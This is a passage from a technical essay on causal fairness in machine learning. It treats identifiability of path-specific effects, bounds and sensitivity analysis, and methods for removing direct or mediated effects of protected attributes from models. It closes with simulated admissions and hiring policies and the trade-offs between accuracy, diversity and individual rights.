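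Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call schooling a recanting witness in such a graph. A variable other than A is a recanting witness if an unfair path and a fair path both pass through it and then split on the way to the outcome. The name refers to a witness who changes their story, since the variable has to respond as if A were 1 on one path and 0 on the other.

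Their proof uses two models that agree on every possible experiment. Retold for the hiring example, there are three equally common types of applicant, and R is 1 for good schooling:

| Type | First model: R(0), R(1) | Second model: R(0), R(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both models, two thirds of people would have good schooling in group 0 and one third would in group 1. Good schooling always leads to a high test score. The employer hires anyone with good schooling or a high score and tosses a coin for the rest, so it hires 83 percent of group 0.

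If we switch A along the unfair path only, an applicant is certain to be hired if either R(0) or R(1) is 1. Everyone in the first model meets this condition, so the hiring rate rises to 100 percent. In the second model, type 3 applicants still depend on the coin, so the rate stays at 83 percent. The unfair effect is therefore 17 percentage points in the first model and zero in the second, and no data on these variables can distinguish the two models.

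Relabelling the direct arrow would not help. Schooling is a recanting witness because of the two routes that pass through it. No variable lies on the arrow A → Y, so its label can neither create nor remove a witness. If the direct arrow is the only unfair path, both routes through schooling are fair and do not conflict. Avin and colleagues prove that, without hidden common causes, an effect is identifiable whenever there is no recanting witness, so in such graphs the label on the direct arrow never determines whether the effect is identifiable. They also note that linear models can avoid the problem, because the effect along a path is then the product of its coefficients, whatever the relation between R(0) and R(1).

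If the analyst defines the direct effect of the protected attribute (A) on the outcome (Y) as every path that bypasses the test score (M), schooling (R) becomes a recanting witness, because A → R → Y counts as direct and A → R → M → Y does not. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes the general problem that cross-world independence fails when A influences a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, even if that cause is measured. Including schooling in the graph as a second mediator solves this for the arrow A → Y.

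Another option is to define the effects differently. Interventional effects replace each person's own mediator with a random draw from a group's distribution, so R(0) and R(1) need not be known jointly. However, *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) points out that the interventional direct and indirect effects do not add up to the average total effect. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) instead splits the cause into components that a future trial could change separately. For race, one component might be what an employer perceives and the other what shaped the applicant's record, which is close to Greiner and Rubin's proposal.

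### A hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome

When M and Y share a hidden cause, the label on the direct arrow can decide whether the effect is identifiable. In the employer's example, suppose the individual differences e in test scores also influence ratings by some other route, with strength k:

M = 2A + e
Y = (2 + 2k)A + (1.5 − k)M + ke + u

Since e = M − 2A, the second equation simplifies to Y = 2A + 1.5M + u for every k. The employer sees the same data in every case, but the effects differ:

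| k | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With k = 1.5, for example, the test score has no effect on ratings, and talent raises both scores and ratings. An employer that counts both the direct and indirect paths as unfair knows that the total effect is 5. If it counts only the indirect path as unfair, it doesn't know whether there is an indirect effect at all.

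The usual regression goes wrong because it compares people with the same test score. At any given score, e is 2 points lower in group 1 than in group 0, so a hidden influence of e on ratings looks like an influence of the group. Shpitser compares this to a hallway light with a switch at each end. Alice and Uma flip their switches independently, but if the light comes on and Alice has not touched hers, she can infer that Uma flipped the other.

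Shpitser's general rule extends the recanting witness from single variables to districts. A district is a set of variables linked by hidden common causes, here M and Y. It is recanting if a fair path and an unfair path both enter it directly from A. The indirect path enters this district at M and the direct path at Y, so the district is recanting only if one of these paths is fair and the other unfair. In that case the path-specific effect is not identifiable, even from experiments on all the variables. Where no district is recanting, the data determine the path-specific effect exactly when they determine the total effect.

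With more than one mediator, only some labels have to match. Suppose A influences Y through two unconnected mediators, and only the first shares a hidden cause with Y. The direct arrow must then have the same label as the path through the first mediator, but the path through the second can have either label.

The standard reading of the Berkeley admissions data treats only the direct path from sex to admission as unfair. If Kruskal was right to suspect a hidden common cause of department and admission, the data are not enough to estimate the effect along that path alone. They could still be enough to estimate the combined effect of the direct path and the path through department, which is all that a rule against both paths requires.

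### Bounds

Data that do not determine an effect may still limit its size. If we allow any hidden common cause of department and admission, the records of Berkeley's six largest departments are compatible with a natural direct effect anywhere from −44.5 to +55.5 points. At the upper extreme, every man would have got in if the committees had treated him as a woman, even in department 6, which rejected 93 percent of the women who applied. The total effect is −14.2 points across the whole range. Analysts can narrow such ranges with further assumptions. For example, Liang and Wu (2025) extend bounds that assume no influence runs in opposite directions for different people, in *Nonparametric Bounds in Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*.

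In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) develop a general method for variables with a limited number of values. They use a search algorithm called FCI, together with background knowledge, to find causal graphs that fit the data. They prove that a hidden variable with a limited number of states can stand in for any hidden cause. With four yes-or-no variables linked by hidden causes, 17 states are enough. A computer then draws thousands of hidden distributions and structural equations that fit the data, calculates the effect for each, and reports the range that contains 95 percent of the results. These ranges are narrower than worst-case bounds, but where the data provide no information, they depend on the starting distribution.

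Rho and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, with a score above 5 out of 10 as the outcome. Their graph has no direct or mediated path from race to the score, so both effects are zero by assumption. The whole gap of 25.4 points between African-American and other defendants then counts as spurious, with a range of 23.5 to 27.7 points. Plečko and Bareinboim had estimated a direct effect of 6 points from the same records, though they grouped defendants differently. Their graph included an arrow from race to the prediction, and bounds can't correct for leaving such an arrow out.

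The data leave the direct effect of age on the COMPAS score uncertain. For a change from under 30 to over 30, the text of the paper gives an effect between −23.5 and +0.1 points. A table gives the effect of the reverse change, for defendants over 30, as +3.3 to +45.1 points. Both ranges suggest that youth raises the score. But the range for the first change across all defendants is −0.4 to +9.8 points, which suggests the opposite. The formula is more useful here than the bounds, because age is a documented input to COMPAS, and Rudin and colleagues found that younger defendants score higher.

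Even when the average direct effect is known, some questions can be answered only with a range. In Berkeley's department 1, if there were no hidden common causes, treating the men as women would have raised their admission rate from 62 to 82 percent. But the share of men who would have been admitted as men and rejected as women could be anywhere from 0 to 18 percent, because nobody sees both decisions for the same person. Yan and colleagues derive such bounds for harm from medical treatments and social policies, separately for the direct and indirect paths.

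Chikahara and colleagues use a similar bound to train fairer models. They want to limit the probability that switching A along the unfair paths would change the decision about a person. They prove that this probability is at most twice what it would be if the decisions with and without the switch were independent. This bound can be very loose. For a blind model that hires half of all applicants, the probability of a change along the direct path is zero, but the bound is 1.

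### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst calculates how strong a hidden cause must be to change the conclusion. For the employer's direct effect to be zero instead of 2, k would have to be −1. The hidden influences on test scores and ratings would then have a correlation of −0.71, so the traits that help people on the test would have to hurt their performance at work. The employer may find that implausible and conclude that some direct effect exists, without knowing its exact size.

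*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* tests how much a hidden cause could alter the estimated direct effect of sex in a credit model trained on 1,000 German loan records. It measures the share of predictions that would change if sex changed along the forbidden direct path. Changes in either direction add to this share, whereas opposite changes would cancel out in an average effect. The estimate was 20.4 percent. When a simulated hidden cause was added at several strengths, the lower end of the confidence interval never fell below 17.2 percent. However, an auditor with access to the model could have counted the changed predictions directly, without considering hidden causes.

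The same study simulated loan data with a direct penalty for one sex. The measure was 43 percent when the graph included the arrow from sex to the outcome and 1.2 percent when it did not. An institution that draws its own graph could therefore pass an audit by leaving out that arrow.

Changing the causal graph can also reverse the sign of the estimated direct effect. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) used heart failure data and estimated a direct effect of −6.88 percent with a benchmark graph and +3.17 percent with a graph inferred by the FCI algorithm. Neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. FCI had classified all but one of the mediators as common causes, so most of what had counted as an indirect effect was counted as spurious instead.

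## What does each choice do to a trained model?

If a developer counts the direct path as unfair, the obvious way to build that decision into the model is to delete the attribute. But deletion changes how the model uses its remaining inputs, which is the main reason to use another method. Every other method needs data on the attribute, at least during training.

### Deleting the attribute

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, illustrate the problem with a bank whose clerks set interest rates by salary and race and ignore the applicant's zip code. If a model is trained on their decisions with race left out of the inputs, it gives the zip code a weight proportional to its correlation with race. If that correlation is 0.6 and the variables have the same scale, the zip code takes on 60 percent of the weight that race had. The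 model thus introduces redlining that was absent from the clerks' decisions, which Grabowicz and colleagues call induced discrimination. The same effect raises the weight on the test score from 1.5 to 2 in the employer's attribute-blind model.

The size of the problem in real data seems to depend on how flexible the model is. Di Stefano and colleagues trained two kinds of model on 71,809 credit records with 58 features, leaving out the customer's age. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and can find complicated patterns. The models' approval rates for customers over 50 and under 50 differed by 5 percentage points with logistic regression and by 28 points with XGBoost. Di Stefano and colleagues suggest that logistic regression is too simple to reconstruct the effect of age from the other inputs. Part of the 28-point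 difference may be a legitimate indirect effect, but a penalty on the direct effect alone cut the difference to 9 points.

### Averaging over the attribute

Another method trains the model with the attribute and removes it afterwards. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed this approach, and Grabowicz and colleagues develop a version of it in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model f(A, M) with the attribute as an input.
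2. For each new person, compute the prediction for every value of A, whatever the person's own value is.
3. Average these predictions, weighting each value of A by its share of the population.

For the employer, the first step gives 2A + 1.5M. Half of the applicants belong to each group, so averaging over A gives 1.5M + 1. The weight on the test score stays at 1.5 because the model estimated it with A included as a separate input. The employer needs to know applicants' groups to train the model but not to score new applicants, and it applies the same formula to everyone.

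Averaging is also more accurate than treating everyone as a member of one group. If the employer set A to 0 for all applicants, the prediction would be 1.5M. If it set A to 1, the prediction would be 1.5M + 2. The excess loss is 2 in both cases, compared with 1 for averaging. Grabowicz and colleagues prove that in linear models, averaging is never less accurate than Chiappa and Gillam's correction with a fixed baseline group.

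In their simulations, the outcome depended on two features and the attribute. As the correlation between the first feature and the attribute rose, the blind model relied more on that feature, while the averaged model did not. In another simulation, the attribute had no direct effect on the outcome but was correlated with a feature that did. Methods that forced equal results for the two groups then began to use a different feature, which was associated with the attribute but had no effect on the outcome. Averaging barely changed the model because there was no direct effect to remove.

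Grabowicz and colleagues also tested the method on COMPAS, a German credit dataset and Adult, a census dataset on income. The averaged models did not use the attribute and kept the influence of the two features most correlated with it. Most of the competing fairness methods produced smaller gaps between groups, but they either used the attribute directly or changed the influence of those features, and some lost much more accuracy. For COMPAS, the researchers first deleted the records of 500 African-American defendants who had not re-offended, to make the bias easier to see, so that result does not describe the original data.

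Preserving a feature's influence is fair only if the feature itself is fair. In the Adult dataset, the feature most correlated with sex is whether the person is a husband. Only one woman is listed as a husband, so a model that averages over sex has to predict the income of female husbands from a single case. The finished model also gives husbands a different prediction, which Weerts and colleagues would probably count as direct sex discrimination under EU law.

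Grabowicz and colleagues recommend a further step when earlier discrimination has affected an input. If an applicant's salary reflects past discrimination, the bank should first model the salary and average the protected attribute out of it, then use the corrected salary in the loan model. Without this correction, the bank passes the discrimination on through the salary.

### Penalising the direct effect during training

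Di Stefano and colleagues keep the attribute out of the model but use it to steer the training. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate each person's probability of belonging to group 1, given all the other inputs. This number, the propensity score, stands in for the whole list of inputs and makes the later steps fast.
2. Regress the recorded outcome on the score and A. The part of the result that depends on A is the estimated direct effect. Remove half of it from one group and add half to the other, which gives a fair target.
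3. After each round of training, regress the model's current predictions on the score and A in the same way.
4. Add a penalty if these predictions depend on A, or if they rise more steeply with the score than the fair target does.

The limit on steepness blocks the proxies. Two people with the same propensity score are equally likely to belong to group 1, so the predictions of a model without A as an input should not depend on A once the score is fixed. If the model uses its inputs as proxies for group membership, its predictions instead change too fast as the score rises. The employer's 2M has this fault, but 1.5M does not.

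Di Stefano and colleagues checked this on simulated data with two pure proxies, variables that depend on the attribute but have no effect on the outcome. As the penalty grew, the weights on the proxies shrank towards zero and the weights on the mediators moved towards their true values. A penalty on the overall gap between groups pushed the weights far from those values.

On real data, the cost varied more with the type of model than with the dataset:

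| Data and model | Performance without penalty | With the strongest penalty | Gap without penalty | With the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, XGBoost | 85% accuracy | 83% | 10 points | 6 points |
| Adult, logistic regression | 82% accuracy | 81% | 9 points | 7 points |
| Credit, XGBoost | 96% precision | 89% | 28 points | 9 points |
| Credit, logistic regression | 86% precision | 85% | 5 points | 4 points |

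Precision here is the share of approved customers who did not default. Its fall from 96 to 89 percent means that the default rate among approved customers rose from 4 to 11 percent, an increase few lenders would consider small.

The method assumes that the direct effect is about the same for everyone with the same propensity score. If the attribute helps some of these people and harms others, the effects can cancel out in the regression and go unpenalized.

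### Correcting a finished model

Nabi and Benkeser start from an unconstrained model and correct its predictions with a formula. The analyst estimates the average unfair effect in the model's predictions, multiplies it by the gradient for each person, divides by the gradient's variance, and subtracts the result from that person's original prediction. Because the gradient depends on A, this method, unlike averaging, requires knowing A for each new person.

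Proxies do not replace the attribute here, mainly because the attribute keeps most of its influence. In the earlier employer example, the corrected model still adds almost 2 points for membership of group 1 at most test scores and makes its large corrections for a few low-scoring members of that group.

Counting the direct path as fair and the indirect path as unfair moves the correction to group 0. The gradient is zero for everyone in group 1, so their predictions stay at 2A + 1.5M. In group 0, which was already behind, the strongest applicants lose points. The prediction for an applicant with a score of 3 drops from 4.5 to 1.5, while the prediction for one with a score of 0 rises by about 0.05. Only about one in 740 members of group 0 scores above 3. The average indirect effect is zero and the excess loss is only 0.08, but the gap between the groups is still 5.

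Nabi and Benkeser also simulated the results of getting part of the model wrong, using four ways of estimating the unfair effect. When the outcome model left out a relevant interaction, two still brought the effect close to zero in large samples. The other two did not, including the estimator designed to tolerate the most errors. That estimator gives a good estimate of the effect on the real outcome even when the outcome model is wrong, but the correction has to cancel the effect in the flawed model's predictions.

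### A network with a target for every path

Plečko and Bareinboim train a neural network with a target for each effect. As in their business necessity test, the target is zero for an unfair path and the size of the effect on the recorded outcome for a fair one. The training loss is the prediction error plus λ times the sum of the squared distances between the effects and their targets, so a larger λ enforces the targets more strictly.

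To choose λ, the procedure trains a network and uses held-out data to test whether any of the network's effects differs from its target. If one does, the procedure raises λ, and otherwise it lowers it. Each round halves the remaining range of values. A small evaluation sample makes violations harder to detect, so a developer with little data may end up with a weaker constraint.

The targets for permitted paths keep proxies from replacing the direct effect, because an indirect effect that grew to absorb the direct one would miss its target. They also close the loophole that a flexible model has when only the direct effect must be zero on average. In the employer's example, a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 3 fix the gap at 3. To narrow the gap from 5 to 3 with the least added loss, any model, however flexible, must lower every prediction for group 1 by 1 point and raise every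 prediction for group 0 by 1 point. The prediction for both groups is then 1.5M + 1, and the excess loss is 1.

### Attributes with many values

All of these methods are easiest to apply when the attribute has two values. Age has many, and a rule that compares two values at a time must cover every pair, which means 1,770 comparisons for 60 ages. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) replaces the comparisons with derivatives, which measure how fast one variable changes with another.

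Each arrow on a path has a derivative, and the product of these derivatives is the attribute's influence along the whole path. In the employer's equations, the direct path has a derivative of 2 and the indirect path has a derivative of 2 × 1.5 = 3. If a path is unfair, the product must be zero in the model for every person, so effects in opposite directions cannot cancel out. If a path is fair, each derivative along it must match the one in the data.

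Edström and colleagues note that leaving an input out of the model satisfies the first requirement but makes the second harder to satisfy. Deleting A, for example, sets the direct derivative to zero but raises the derivative for the test score from 1.5 to 2. They prefer to keep the input and force its derivative to zero, or to replace a variable earlier on the path with an artificial version. A developer who objects to age influencing predictions through prior offences could generate an offence count that does not change with age and predict from that.

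Sometimes no model can satisfy both requirements. Edström and colleagues give the exact condition under which a model can, and when none can, their algorithm lets the developer trade one requirement against the other. They report that the algorithm performs better than earlier methods for continuous attributes when the permitted effects have to match the data.

Applied to the employer with only the direct path unfair, the methods give the following results, leaving out the intercepts:

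| Method | Needs A for each new prediction | Employer's model | Group gap | Do proxies take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A | No | 2M | 4 | Yes |
| Average over A | No | 1.5M | 3 | No |
| Penalise the direct effect | No | 1.5M | 3 | Less as the penalty grows |
| Correct the average effect | Yes | Close to 2A + 1.5M | 4.93 | No, but A keeps most of its influence |
| Network with a target for every path | Yes | 1.5M | 3 | No |
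| Tune the derivatives | No | 1.5M | 3 | No |

### How much accuracy each path costs

Plečko and Bareinboim use their networks to measure how much accuracy a developer loses by treating each path as unfair. Direct, indirect and spurious effects can form eight possible unfair sets, so they train one network for each set. Starting with an empty set, they add one effect at a time and record how much the error rises and the gap changes at each step. Averaging over the six possible orders, as in the employer's example, gives each effect's share of the lost accuracy. The number of networks doubles with every additional path, so ten separate paths would require 1,024.

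Plečko and Bareinboim also divide the average reduction in the gap from removing each effect by the average excess loss. For the employer, the direct effect accounts for 2 points of the gap and 2.5 of the loss, a ratio of 0.8. The indirect effect accounts for 3 points of the gap and 6 of the loss, a ratio of 0.5. Removing the direct effect therefore reduces the gap more per unit of accuracy lost. The ratio is less useful when the loss is close to zero, because small estimation errors then change it a lot. If the loss is exactly zero, they set the ratio to zero, so a path that can be removed without any loss gets the same score as one whose removal doesn't reduce the gap.

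Their published formula for the loss in the linear case mistakenly halves the term that combines the direct and indirect effects. As a result, it gives the employer a total excess loss of 11.75 without an intercept, instead of the correct 14.75. The experiments do not depend on this formula.

The main experiment used the 2018 US census data on government employees. The networks predicted the logarithm of salary from sex, age, race, nationality, family status, education and work. The figures below are the ranges over the four steps at which each effect could enter the unfair set:

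| Effect removed | Rise in typical error (RMSE) | Change in the gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 to 0.01 | Narrows by 0.20 |
| Indirect | 0.06 to 0.07 | Narrows by 0.15 |
| Spurious | 0.02 to 0.03 | Widens by 0.06 |

If the logarithm is natural, a gap of 0.20 means that men earn about 22 percent more than women. Removing the direct effect produced the largest reduction in the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy more because the network had to change how it used education, work and family status, which also help predict earnings differences between people of the same sex. In Plečko and Bareinboim's scenario, the government chooses the model without the direct effect.

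In the appendix to the full version of their paper, Plečko and Bareinboim report results for COMPAS. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random re-offender above a random person who did not re-offend. Guessing gives 0.5. Removing the indirect effect of race lowered AUROC by about 12 percent and removing the spurious effect lowered it by about 6 percent, while removing the direct effect had a negligible impact. The gap between white and non-white defendants narrowed by 5 percent without the indirect effect and by 3 percent without the spurious one. Removing the spurious effect therefore narrowed the gap slightly more for each percent of AUROC lost (0.5 percent against about 0.4). In their scenario, the analysts propose a model that removes the direct and spurious effects and keeps the indirect one.

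The appendix also covers credit card defaults, with sex as the attribute. Removing the direct or spurious effect did not detectably lower AUROC or change the gap. Removing the indirect effect lowered AUROC by 5 percent and narrowed the gap by 1.5 percent. In this scenario, the bank's development team keeps every effect. After talking with a regulatory consultant, the team decides it can justify using the mediators because they reflect customers' spending behaviour.

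Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. But in their own results, removing only the direct path reduced accuracy little, if at all, on all three datasets.

### Why a low cost does not settle the dispute

Removing the direct effect added little error on either dataset, but for different reasons. In the COMPAS data, race had almost no direct effect on re-offending, so there was almost nothing to remove. In the census data, the direct effect on pay was large, but salaries vary so much that ignoring it added little to the total error. With equal numbers of men and women, ignoring a difference of 0.20 between them adds 0.20²/4 = 0.01 to the mean squared error. A root mean squared error of 0.7 would therefore rise only to about 0.707.

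The loss of accuracy also depends on the sizes of the groups. If only 2 percent of the employer's applicants belonged to group 1, removing the direct effect would add 4 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.08 to the squared error, compared with 1 when the groups are equal in size. But each applicant from group 1 would lose 1.96 points instead of 1. The average error rises little because few applicants' predictions change much. For the same reason, correcting a model that wrongly penalises a small minority would barely improve its overall accuracy.

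All these losses measure how well a model predicts the recorded outcome. If supervisors inflated group 1's ratings, the excess loss of 1 arises because the model no longer predicts their favouritism. If the test understated that group's skill, the excess loss means the model has lost real information about applicants. Adding work experience to the model would bring the direct effect to zero, along with the excess loss from removing it, but would not change how anyone had treated the applicants.

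An employer that wants to use sex because it improves predictions has a weaker case for keeping the direct path if the improvement is as small as in the census data, since a ban would barely reduce accuracy. That is a reason to accept the ban in this case, but someone who thinks the direct effect is unfair would want to remove it even if accuracy fell a lot.

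## Who gains and who loses when decisions may use the attribute directly?

When a university has limited places, a rule that lets it use race directly gives places to some applicants and takes them from others. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues discuss an admissions office that considers race directly as part of an affirmative action policy, but wants to block the influence of race through cultural bias in standardised tests. The office treats the direct path as fair and a mediated path as unfair, which is the opposite of how most authors label them. US universities can no longer give race this direct role, but the same choice arises wherever a decision-maker wants to favour a disadvantaged group.

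### The simulated applicants

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulate 100,000 applicants for 50,000 places. A third of the applicants belong to a target group, which has had fewer educational opportunities on average. Opportunity improves an applicant's preparation for college, and both opportunity and preparation raise the test score. The committee sees only race and the score. With A = 1 for the target group and independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1, the equations are

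opportunity = 1 − A + noise
preparation = opportunity + noise
score = 50 + 4 × opportunity + 4 × preparation + opportunity × preparation + 7 × noise

The average score is 51 in the target group and 60 among everyone else. An admitted applicant's chance of graduating depends only on preparation, and averages 50 percent in the target group and 67.5 percent among the others. The committee wants both graduates and diversity, so it values admitting an applicant at

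chance of graduating if admitted + λ × A

where λ is zero or more. The main results use λ = 1/4, which puts an applicant from the target group with a 50 percent chance of graduating level with another applicant whose chance is 75 percent.

For each causal criterion they test, Nilforoshan and colleagues find that the best policy it allows produces fewer graduates and admits fewer people from the target group than some other policy with the same number of places. They call the allowed policy strongly Pareto dominated, because every decision-maker in the family would prefer the alternative, whatever the value of λ. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, repeat the exercise with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them, and find the same pattern.

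### How the unfair set changes admissions

If only the direct path is unfair, the committee must give applicants with the same score the same chance of admission, whatever their race. In effect, it must ignore race, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues call blinding. The best policy of this kind is a single cutoff at a score of about 56. It admits roughly 60 percent of the majority and 30 percent of the target group, and about 39,000 of the 50,000 admitted students graduate.

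The result is very different if the path from opportunity to the test score is unfair. In its strict form, the criterion must hold for every combination of race and score. Suppose first that the direct path is unfair too, so that switching an applicant's race changes both the score and the race the committee sees. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take the applicants with the highest chance of admission, say 80 percent.
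2. Had they belonged to the other group, they would have had a range of different scores. Fairness requires their average chance of admission in that case to be 80 percent as well.
3. Nobody has a chance above 80 percent, so the average can reach 80 only if each of those scores carries a chance of exactly 80 percent.
4. If every score was possible for them, everyone in the other group has an 80 percent chance.
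5. Anyone else in the first group would also have had one of those scores after a switch, so their chance must be 80 percent too.

The university therefore has to hold a lottery. With places for half of the applicants, everyone has a 50 percent chance of admission, and about 31,000 of those admitted graduate. If the university instead admitted the higher-scoring half of each group, it would take as many people from the target group as the lottery does and get about 38,500 graduates. It could then move a few places to the target group, which would admit more of that group than the lottery does and still produce more graduates.

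If the direct path is fair, as the affirmative action office wants, only the score changes in the comparison, and the committee still sees the applicant's actual race. The argument then applies within each group separately, so everyone in a group must have the same chance, but the two groups can have different chances. The office could give the target group better odds, but it couldn't prefer stronger applicants in either group, just as the employer's predictor 5A used the group and ignored the test score. Nilforoshan and colleagues instead state the result as one chance for everybody, because their proof also switches race in the decision, although their worked example does not.

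The proof works only if switching race can turn any score into any other. The simulated scores meet this condition because they include the term opportunity × preparation. Along the unfair path, a switch moves an applicant's score by 4 points plus their preparation, which the committee cannot see. Without that term, every score would move by 4 points. If the direct path were also unfair, a cutoff 4 points lower for the target group would then satisfy the criterion, and the university wouldn't need a lottery. If the direct path were fair, any cutoff would still fail, because the switch would move some applicants' scores across the cutoff without changing the cutoff itself. Permitting direct use thus rules out a lower cutoff, the obvious correction for a biased test, unless the analyst counts that cutoff as part of the test-score path, as Chiappa and Gillam do with their corrections.

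Nilforoshan and colleagues add that the committee may use a variable that race does not affect. For example, if the committee also knew applicants' ages, it could admit people by age alone. The researchers regard this as an unintended result of the mathematics.

### Separate cutoffs for each group

Without a fairness constraint, every efficient policy sets a cutoff for each group. If the university rejects one applicant and admits another from the same group who is less likely to graduate, swapping them raises the expected number of graduates and leaves diversity unchanged. Race has a direct effect on the decision only if the groups' cutoffs fall at different test scores, because then two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their race.

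To see when each case arises, suppose the employer hires half of the applicants and test scores are normally distributed within each group. Group 0 has lower scores and ratings, and the employer may attach extra value to hiring from it.

| Extra value of a hire from group 0, in rating points | Cutoff for group 0 | Cutoff for group 1 | Share of group 0 hired | Share of group 1 hired | Average rating of those hired |
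|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 5% | 95% | 5.06 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 16% | 84% | 4.93 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 3.70 |
| Lottery | none | none | 50% | 50% | 2.50 |

Whether a disadvantaged group gains from permission to use the attribute depends on what the decision-maker wants. An employer who cares only about ratings uses the attribute against group 0, because its members get ratings 2 points lower at the same score. Banning direct use in this case triples the share of group 0 that gets a job and lowers the average rating of hires by 0.13 points. An employer who values a hire from group 0 at more than 2 rating points uses the attribute in that group's favour, so a ban takes jobs from group 0. At exactly 2 points, the preference cancels the direct effect and the employer has no use for the attribute.

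When the only input is one test score, the blind predictors 2M and 1.5M rank applicants in the same order. When the employer has several inputs, the two approaches can produce different rankings. If a blind model gives weight to neighbourhood as a stand-in for group, it may rank the weaker of two applicants from group 0 higher because of where that person lives. Every employer in the table would do better with a model that ranked the two correctly. In a linear model, averaging over the attribute produces the correct ranking.

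The third row is also counterfactually fair, because changing an applicant's group would move both the score and the cutoff by 2 points. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that a policy can almost never be both fair in this way and efficient. With two groups, there are two cutoffs to set, and the number of places and one fairness condition are enough to determine both. Any further condition holds only by coincidence, and a slight change in the population would break it. Counterfactual fairness imposes a condition for each combination of characteristics, which is usually far too many for two cutoffs to satisfy.

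The theorem does not apply to the employer because it assumes that people's actual and counterfactual prospects can vary separately, and in this example one determines the other exactly. It does not apply to a ban on the direct path alone for the same reason, since the score does not change when the committee imagines a different race. Both theorems therefore count against strict rules on mediated paths, but not against a ban on direct use alone.

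### The committee's preferences and the applicants' claims

Whether a policy counts as "dominated" depends on the committee's preferences. The theorem assumes that all decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank applicants within a group, and disagree only about how to compare applicants across groups. In the admissions example, nobody gives diversity a negative weight. A member who wanted to reward applicants for doing well after poor schooling might rank people within a group differently. If that member's preferences were included, fewer policies would count as dominated.

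Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that the lottery result does not apply to versions of the criterion that do not compare applicants at every combination of characteristics, including those of Nabi and Shpitser. If the rule requires only that race have no total effect on average, the university need only admit the same share of each group. Admitting the higher-scoring half of each group does that and is efficient. But this rule protects no individual from unfair treatment, which was the reason for the stricter version.

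Corbett-Davies and colleagues want designers to judge an algorithm by its consequences. They think a university has to balance academic preparation against diversity openly, and that formal fairness rules are poor tools for this. People who see a ban on direct use as a right can reject this approach. In an earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe two traditions in US legal thought that help explain the disagreement. In one, any classification by race is objectionable, which makes affirmative action suspect. In the other, the objection is to practices that keep a disadvantaged group down, so affirmative action can be desirable.

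A defender of the first tradition can say that the ban was never a means to more graduates or more diversity, so a policy that produces more of both does not refute it. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Manhart*, where accurate averages did not justify charging an individual woman more. The right also belongs to the applicants, who are not on the committee. If the university replaces its lottery with a cutoff for each group, the whole committee may be pleased, but 50,000 applicants lose an even chance of a place. An applicant who misses their own group's cutoff but would have met the other group's has a complaint, however many students graduate in total.

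But a ban can also leave individuals with complaints. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 re-offended about as often as men with a score of 5. If judges detain everyone above a fixed score, they will detain some women who are less dangerous than men they release. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this discrimination against women. A defender of the ban could correctly reply that the judge treats a woman exactly as he would treat a man with her score, but she is still in jail because the court ignored a fact in her favour. The argument from rights is stronger in admissions, where using race helps one applicant at another's expense, than in detention cases where using sex would let a court detain fewer people without making the public less safe.

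Even judged only by its results, a ban on direct use does little harm in these examples. A single cutoff is efficient in both, and the ban only stops the decision-maker from choosing a different balance between the groups. Someone who believes in the right can accept that harm without also accepting a lottery.

### Decisions that change the outcome

Unlike an admissions committee predicting who will graduate, a doctor deciding whether to operate needs to know how much difference the operation would make. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) defines a patient's benefit as the chance of a good outcome with treatment minus the chance without it, given everything the doctor can observe. Its criterion, benefit fairness, requires that among patients with the same benefit, the chance of treatment not depend on the protected attribute. A hospital satisfies this criterion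 and achieves the best possible average outcome if it treats patients in order of benefit until it runs out of capacity, breaking ties at the same rate in each group.

Benefit fairness permits some direct effects. If surgery helped men more than women who were equally ill, a hospital that ranked patients by benefit would treat more men, and sex would directly affect its decisions. Plečko and Bareinboim describe benefit fairness as a minimal requirement for decisions. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, they had described the absence of a direct effect that way. Alongside benefit fairness, they let the decision-maker also require that the attribute not influence the benefit along any path the decision-maker considers unfair.

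In their invented example, only half of the cancer patients can have surgery. Severity runs from 0 to 1, and surgery raises the chance of survival by a third of the severity for both sexes. The best policy is to operate on everyone with a severity above 0.5, which is 75 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women. Sex has no direct effect. The women are less ill because regular screening catches their cancers earlier.

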